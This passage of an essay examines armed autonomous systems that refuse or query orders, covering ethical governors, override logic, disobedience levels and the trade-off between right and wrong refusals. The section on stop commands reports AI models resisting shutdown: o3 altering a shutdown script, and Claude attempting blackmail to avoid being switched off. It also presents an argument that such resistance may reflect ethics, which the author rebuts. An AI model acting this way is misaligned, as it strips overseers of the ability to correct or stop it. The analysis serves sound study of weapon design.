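In the strike dilemma, the governor would probably launch too. It uses a scale of military importance from 1, which permits no collateral damage, to 5, which permits a high level of it. The convoy rated only 2, and officers would surely rate bombers about to attack much higher. Whoever assigns that rating largely determines what happens to the child before she enters the blast zone. But if the commanders have only permitted the strike, and no mission rule requires it, the third check blocks the launch.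 The outcome would then depend on whether their approval counts as an order, which is unclear in the story.

The simulations show that the software applies its rules as written, but not that a drone could supply it with the facts, because the damage figures were hypothetical and the simulated drone had already identified its targets correctly. Arkin and his co-authors acknowledge that they assume future sensors can provide those facts.

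Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, added a "responsibility advisor" for the people who use the drone. They answer with an "unequivocal yes" when they ask whether such a machine has a responsibility to refuse an unethical order. Before a mission, the operator has to read and tick every rule that could require an attack, and then type her name to accept responsibility. During the mission she can override the governor:

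$$F = G \oplus O$$

*G* is true if the governor permits firing, *O* is true if the operator overrides the governor, and *F* is the final permission to fire. The symbol ⊕ means that *F* is true when exactly one of *G* and *O* is true. An override therefore reverses the governor's decision, whether that was to permit firing or to refuse it.

The design deliberately makes it harder to force the weapon to fire than to stop it. One operator can stop it at once. Forcing it to fire takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he hoped a message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. The 2009 report suggests leaving out the power to force the weapon to fire, so that the system can err only by not firing.

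However, if the operator overrides the governor to stop an attack just as the governor withdraws its own permission, the two actions cancel out in the formula and the weapon may fire, unless the two-person check prevents it. A separate stop switch that always takes priority would be safer.

Arkin and his colleagues built part of the advisor and tested it with an experimenter posing as a new user. It displayed the right rules for two missions. They left it to later experiments to test whether operators who tick the boxes obey the law of war more often. They may not, since people often accept the terms of a software licence without reading them.

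Arkin told Hyman that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use his work. The department's research agency, DARPA, has since funded a related project. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission, including the convoy one, and scoring its readiness. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum. Added letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. The scoring system is still under development.

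### Checking an order before accepting it

The governor examines attacks but doesn't need to represent who ordered them. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, start from the order itself. Their robot should accept a directive only if it passes five tests:

1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to?
3. **Priority and timing.** Can it do it now, given its other goals?
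4. **Role.** Does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to?
5. **Permissibility.** Would doing it violate a norm?

The last two tests come together in one rule:

$$\text{obliged}(g) \wedge \neg\,\text{may decline}(g) \Rightarrow \text{adopt}(g)$$

Briggs and Scheutz's robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to pursue that goal and no principle permits it to decline. They programmed one such principle, that any agent may decline an action that could harm a person or the robot.

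They demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no floor ahead and it declined, giving that as its reason. It declined again when the person repeated the order, but walked after the person promised to catch it. In a separate demonstration, the robot rejected a command because the speaker lacked the necessary authority.

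The promise worked because the safety rule allows exceptions and the robot accepted the speaker's claim without checking it. That is reasonable for a toy-sized robot with its inventor standing beside it. A weapon would have to check that the speaker is authorized to make an exception and that the claim behind it is true, because a commander can say "the child has gone" without having looked, and an enemy who has broken into the radio link can send the same message.

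There is better evidence about how people react to a refusal. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues review experiments in which participants told a robot to knock over towers of cans, and the robot protested when told to knock over the one it had just built. The robot would comply after three repeated requests, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before that point. A hidden person controlled the robot, so the experiments tested its influence on people, not its moral reasoning. They suggest that a machine's protest can make a commander reconsider, but the protest would have the same effect if the machine were wrong.

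### Levels of disobedience and rules for overrides

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, takes guide dogs as a model, since trainers teach them to ignore a command to step in front of a car. Her scale matches the kind of disobedience to the machine's autonomy:

- **Level 0:** the machine follows a fixed program and can't intentionally disobey.
- **Level 1:** it volunteers corrections, which the human may reject.
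- **Level 2:** it declines an instruction, like the dog that won't cross.
- **Level 3:** it takes control from the human for a limited time.
- **Level 4:** it breaks the limits its designers set, such as a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire.
- **Level 5:** it rejects its whole mission.

At level 2 of disobedience the machine refuses an order, but from level 3 upwards it takes the decision away from its commanders. At level 4, an armed drone might leave its authorised area to attack something it judged more dangerous. Approving of a drone that refuses to fire on prisoners is no reason to want a drone that does this.

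Mirsky also uses a five-step procedure that she developed with the computer scientist Peter Stone. The machine keeps a standing objective, interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it, checks that plan against both objectives, and *mediates* if they conflict. Mediation can mean proposing another plan, asking a question or overriding the command. Inferring the plan makes the procedure more helpful than a veto. A guide robot could judge the next turn safe but recognise that the route leads to a dangerous crossing, and suggest another way before reaching it. The article makes a conceptual argument and reports no test of the scale.

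*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after a machine refuses a request. The proposed machine checks whether a request is feasible, safe, acceptable under laws and other norms, and efficient. It must give reasons for any refusal, and the user can sometimes overrule it by showing that she has the authority and accepting liability.

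In a position paper, Slavkovik and colleagues list the refusals that a user may overrule, but they have not built the machine. Their examples are robot taxis, nurses and household assistants, so the list was plainly not written for weapons. It lets the user overrule a refusal based on illegality, but not one that protects other people nearby. An order to shoot prisoners is both illegal and dangerous to other people, so the two rules conflict over whether a commander could overrule the refusal. Even if the illegality rule applied, the commander's signature might help a prosecutor but would not make the shooting lawful. For plainly criminal orders, the 2009 suggestion to build the machine without a way to force it to fire is better.

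### The strike dilemma as a procedure

A weapon designer could combine parts of these proposals. Suppose the commanders approve the strike at 10:00 and the child enters the blast zone at 10:04. The machine first confirms that the order came from someone with authority. It then compares the scene with the one the commanders approved and finds a civilian who wasn't there. No absolute prohibition applies, so it looks for another release point or a short delay that would spare her. If it finds neither, its designers must have chosen one of four responses:

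| Response | Who decides next | Record needed to assign blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply:** launch on the original approval | Nobody | Whether the software detected the child, and who decided that it need not report her |
| **Query:** report the child and ask for confirmation | The commander who gave the approval | What the message showed her, how long she had and what she answered |
| **Hold and escalate:** lock the missile until a more senior officer releases it | The senior officer | When the message arrived, and the officer's reasons for releasing the missile or not |
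| **Refuse:** decline to launch at all | The commanders, who may send another crew | Which rule caused the refusal, who approved the rule and whether another crew was available |

If the machine complies without reporting the child, the commanders can truthfully say that they approved a different strike. Much of the blame then belongs to whoever decided that the machine needn't report her. If the machine shows them the child and requests confirmation, they lose that excuse, because a commander who then confirms the launch has accepted the risk of killing her.

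Both the query and the hold need a default for when nobody answers. If the bombers will leave at 10:10 and nobody has answered by 10:09, the machine will either fire or not, and somebody has to choose which when writing the software. An enemy who can jam the radio can trigger that default at will. If the default is to hold, an unanswered query becomes a refusal, and investigators should treat it as one.

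A query is also the wrong response to some orders. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot that asks for clarification of an improper request, instead of rejecting it, can badly influence the speaker and bystanders. Asking "Do you want me to shoot the prisoners?" implies that a yes would justify shooting them. In the strike dilemma, a yes from a properly informed commander may well justify the strike, so a query or a hold suits that case better than a flat refusal.

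### The cost of wrong refusals

Any system that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 20 of an army's 2,000 orders are unlawful, and that a machine refuses 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It rightly refuses 18 unlawful orders, obeys the other 2, and wrongly refuses 99 of the 1,980 lawful ones. Of its 117 refusals, 85 percent are mistakes, although the machine judges each kind of order correctly at least 90 percent of the time. This happens because lawful orders are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more wrong refusals than right ones.

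This doesn't make the machine useless. Let *U* be the average harm from carrying out an unlawful order and *L* the average harm from wrongly refusing a lawful one. Compared with a machine that always obeys, the refusing machine prevents 18*U* of harm and causes 99*L*, so it does more good than harm if *U* is more than 5.5 times *L*. The break-even point depends heavily on how common unlawful orders are:

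| Unlawful orders in 2,000 | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Refusal pays if *U*/*L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 55.5 |
| 20 | 18 | 99 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 180 | 90 | 0.5 |

A disciplined army would probably rank near the top of the table and a militia with a record of massacres near the bottom. Unfortunately, the militia is less likely to buy a machine that can refuse an order.

How sensitive the machine should be also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A second machine might catch only 60 percent of unlawful orders but wrongly refuse just 1 percent of lawful ones. With 20 unlawful orders, it would correctly refuse 12 and wrongly refuse about 20 lawful ones. If an unlawful order does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the second machine is better, with a net benefit of about 100*L* against 81*L* for the first. At twenty times the harm, the first is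 better, with 261*L* against 220*L*.

Orders also differ greatly in ways that an average doesn't show. Wrongly refusing to bomb an empty depot may waste an afternoon, whereas wrongly cancelling the strike on the bombers may lead to dozens of deaths. Shooting prisoners is a crime with almost no legitimate military value. It therefore makes sense for a machine to refuse outright the few orders that are plainly criminal and send doubtful ones to a person. If the person answers quickly, most of the 99 wrong refusals become short delays.

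But a commander who learns that 85 percent of the machine's objections are wrong will start to dismiss them without reading them. If she overrides all 117, she'll be right 99 times but will also carry out the 18 unlawful orders the machine caught. A designer who counts on human review therefore has to keep false alarms rare, or send the objections to someone outside the unit who has time to examine them.

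### Obedience, refusal or a human decision

Supporters of strict obedience can argue that it makes drones predictable. A commander coordinating aircraft, artillery and infantry has to know that a drone will fire when she orders it to, because other people may die if it doesn't. They can also repeat the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic, because nobody elected the programmer whose rule stops the drone from firing.

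Enemies can exploit refusal as well. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen et al., 2023) notes that an enemy may use human shields or hide weapons in hospitals and houses of worship. If every drone holds fire when a child appears, an enemy willing to endanger children has a reason to keep them nearby, and child-sized dummies might work too. Enemies can try the same tactics on human pilots, but one dummy is unlikely to fool every pilot.

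These arguments are strongest against unpredictable refusals, such as those of a language model that refuses a strike in one country but not in another. They are weaker against a short list of published rules, because a commander can plan around a drone that will never fire on a wounded soldier. Strict obedience is also vulnerable to deception, since a drone that does whatever it's told will obey an impostor.

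Armies lose a check on crimes when machines replace soldiers who might have refused an order, and the argument for machines that can refuse is that they would keep some of that check. One mission in the 2009 test of the responsibility advisor came from video footage of an American Apache helicopter. The crew fire on three insurgents, and someone then instructs the pilot to kill the wounded survivor. The ethical governor has a rule for this case, under which it reclassifies a wounded or surrendering fighter as a non-combatant and sends friendly forces a request to take him prisoner. Anger and career concerns don't affect the rule, but applying it depends on detecting by camera that the man is wounded.

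The check works only against people who don't control the software. A lieutenant may be unable to remove the rule, but a government that intends to commit atrocities can buy drones without it. Machine refusal therefore protects better against a rogue unit than against a criminal state, though its more idealistic supporters would like roughly the reverse.

In Van Diggelen and colleagues' account of meaningful human control, humans make every moral decision and machines may only carry out decisions that humans have already made. People can exercise this control beforehand, when they have more time to think, or at the moment of action, when they have more information. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend doing both. In the strike dilemma, the approval is control exercised beforehand, and the child's arrival is a reason for people to exercise control again at the moment of action.

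They admit that the boundary is hard to draw. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that its crew made at launch, but the case of an unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear. They also warn that an operator who gets the decision with three seconds left and a blurred picture has an impossible task and becomes a scapegoat for a badly designed system.

In Engelsberg Ideas, David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that some attacks leave no time for human involvement. In 2014 he chaired a commission that concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He has changed his mind because of recent AI, and now thinks that commanders could set explicit weights for factors such as military effect and civilian harm, which a machine could apply and log. The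 commander who set the weights would be accountable for the result.

His best example is a warship under attack by a drone swarm, with seconds to respond and probably few civilians nearby. In the strike dilemma, there are usually minutes to decide and a child is at risk, so the argument from speed doesn't apply. A log of weights would help an inquiry by showing how much importance the commander gave to a civilian's life, but the inquiry would still have to judge whether that was enough and whether the recognition software had detected the civilian.

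The three positions conflict less if each covers different orders. A machine could refuse a few plainly criminal orders, refer doubtful ones to a person who has time to decide, and obey the rest. People would still disagree about where the doubtful cases begin, but they would have a written list to debate.

### Refusing to fire and resisting a stop command

A machine that refuses to fire and a machine that refuses to stop are both disobedient, but the dangers are very different. A weapon can follow this rule:

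$$\text{fire} = A \wedge P \wedge \neg S$$

The machine fires only if a human with authority has ordered the attack, its own rules permit it, and no one has told it to stop. Letting the machine refuse an order adds one more way to prevent an attack. Letting it resist a stop command means it can go on killing after every human in charge wants it to stop.

Wanting a drone to refuse unlawful attacks is consistent with wanting it always to obey a command to stop, just as a pilot can refuse to fire and still hand over the aircraft.

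Boland (2025), in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, is more permissive of machines that resist. He objects to safety tests that treat obedience as a substitute for ethics and reads some cases of resistance to shutdown as early signs of ethical reasoning. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model was working through basic maths problems when it received a warning that asking for the next one would lead to a shutdown. In 7 of 100 runs, it altered the shutdown script or command. In another test, Anthropic's Claude had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It discovered that an executive planned to switch it off and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him.

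The maths test is poor evidence for Boland's reading, because no one would have suffered if the problems had gone unsolved. The blackmail case fits it better, since Claude cited its mission and harm to American interests in its recorded reasoning. But that motive makes the behaviour more alarming in a weapon. A drone that resists shutdown because its mission matters could reason that the bombers will kill a crowd, that its commanders have lost their nerve, and that it must launch despite their order to cancel.

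Boland is right that a test which rewards only obedience would count refusing an atrocity as a failure. Designers can fix that by running two separate sets of trials, one to test whether the machine refuses unlawful orders to attack and another to test whether it obeys commands to stop.

Always accepting a stop command also carries risks. An enemy might forge the command, or an officer might tell a ship's defences to stand down while a missile is approaching. Designers can reduce the first risk by authenticating the command, and the second by requiring more than one person to switch off a defence that is already engaged, as long as humans, not the machine, make that rule. Designers also need to define "stop" for a missile in flight, which can't halt and might have to steer towards empty ground instead.

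The larger drawback is that a commander can switch off a machine that refuses and find a soldier who will obey. A machine that doesn't resist being switched off can't prevent the crime by itself. It can record that the commander received an objection and went ahead, but other people will then have to act on that record.

### What blame studies can contribute

Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot apply Malle's theory of blame when it phrases a refusal. The robot would estimate how much blame it would deserve for complying, how much the speaker deserves for asking, how much of the speaker's blame to express, and how much blame will follow from the refusal itself. This is a more limited use of blame than building whichever machine the public would blame least. In one experiment with 58 people, viewers found a robot too harsh when it rebuked someone for a minor request to cheat at a board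 game. They found it not quite harsh enough when it answered a request to look for money in another person's wallet with a mild question.

The blame estimates can help a machine choose its words, but using them to choose its actions would be dangerous. Participants in the strike studies blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching. A machine that minimised expected blame could therefore learn to fire in doubtful cases because of people's attitude to disobedience, not because of anything about the child.

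Malle and Scheutz argue that if people can't infer a machine's reasons as they can a pilot's, the machine will have to explicitly justify its decisions so that people can understand and accept them. The command-structure explanation of the blame asymmetry suggests that designers should also make the machine's place in the hierarchy visible, so that people know whose order it was carrying out and who could have withdrawn it.

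Understanding a decision and accepting it are separate aims, but the advice treats them as one. People blame a pilot less for launching a strike if the pilot was ordered to. If orders came to reduce blame for drones too, an army could make a harmful strike easier to excuse by describing the drone as a loyal subordinate. A drone that cancelled an ordered strike might also be blamed more, as a pilot is, which would give its makers another reason to build one that launches.

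A visible command structure is still useful if it directs attention to the people in it. The public can learn whom to question from "Colonel Reed approved this strike at 10:00 and confirmed it at 10:06 after seeing the child", but almost nothing from "the system acted within its chain of command". The machine should also record its reasons before it acts, include the facts that counted against the attack, and keep the record where the unit can't edit it. A fluent explanation that a language model writes afterwards may persuade people without describing what caused the launch.

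Researchers could test whether a machine's explanation helps people judge a strike or merely reassures them. They would show participants good and bad strikes, with and without the explanation. An explanation that helps people judge should lower blame only for the good strikes. If it lowers blame for the bad ones too, it merely reassures people and serves the army as public relations.

A harder problem is whether designers should hold machines to the standard that people apply to humans. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) call cases where the standards diverge "agent-type value forks". They found that when resources are scarce, people more often want an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit (reported in Chen and Xie, 2026, *The Alignment Target Problem*). A hospital that built its software on this finding might treat the same patient differently depending on whether a doctor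 or a machine made the decision. The patient could reasonably ask why, and the preference of most people in a survey would be a weak justification.

Chen and Xie found that opinion also depends on whether the survey mentions the designers. They told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. One group judged a repairman and a second judged a robot. A third read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and a fourth judged what the engineers should program it to do.

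| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The small difference between the repairman and the robot could be due to chance. But support for diverting the train was 13 points lower when people judged the engineers than when they judged the robot alone, although the train, the miners and the robot's action were the same. Chen and Xie suggest that people may expect more of programmers because programmers have time to reflect. The experiment also can't rule out that the word "company" made some participants suspicious.

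The fourth question is closest to the one a weapon designer faces, so a survey about the drone alone may overstate support for what the drone's makers are doing. But a majority in every group favoured diverting the train, so a designer who followed the majority would build the same robot whichever group was surveyed. The differences between groups would matter more for a strike that divided opinion evenly.

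The four percentages can't establish which standard is right. To decide that, a designer needs a difference between humans and machines that justifies treating them differently. Arkin and his co-authors offer a good one. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, but a robot has no life to protect and can risk being destroyed to be surer of its target. That is a reason to demand more restraint from an armed robot than from a frightened soldier, even if most people surveyed disagreed.
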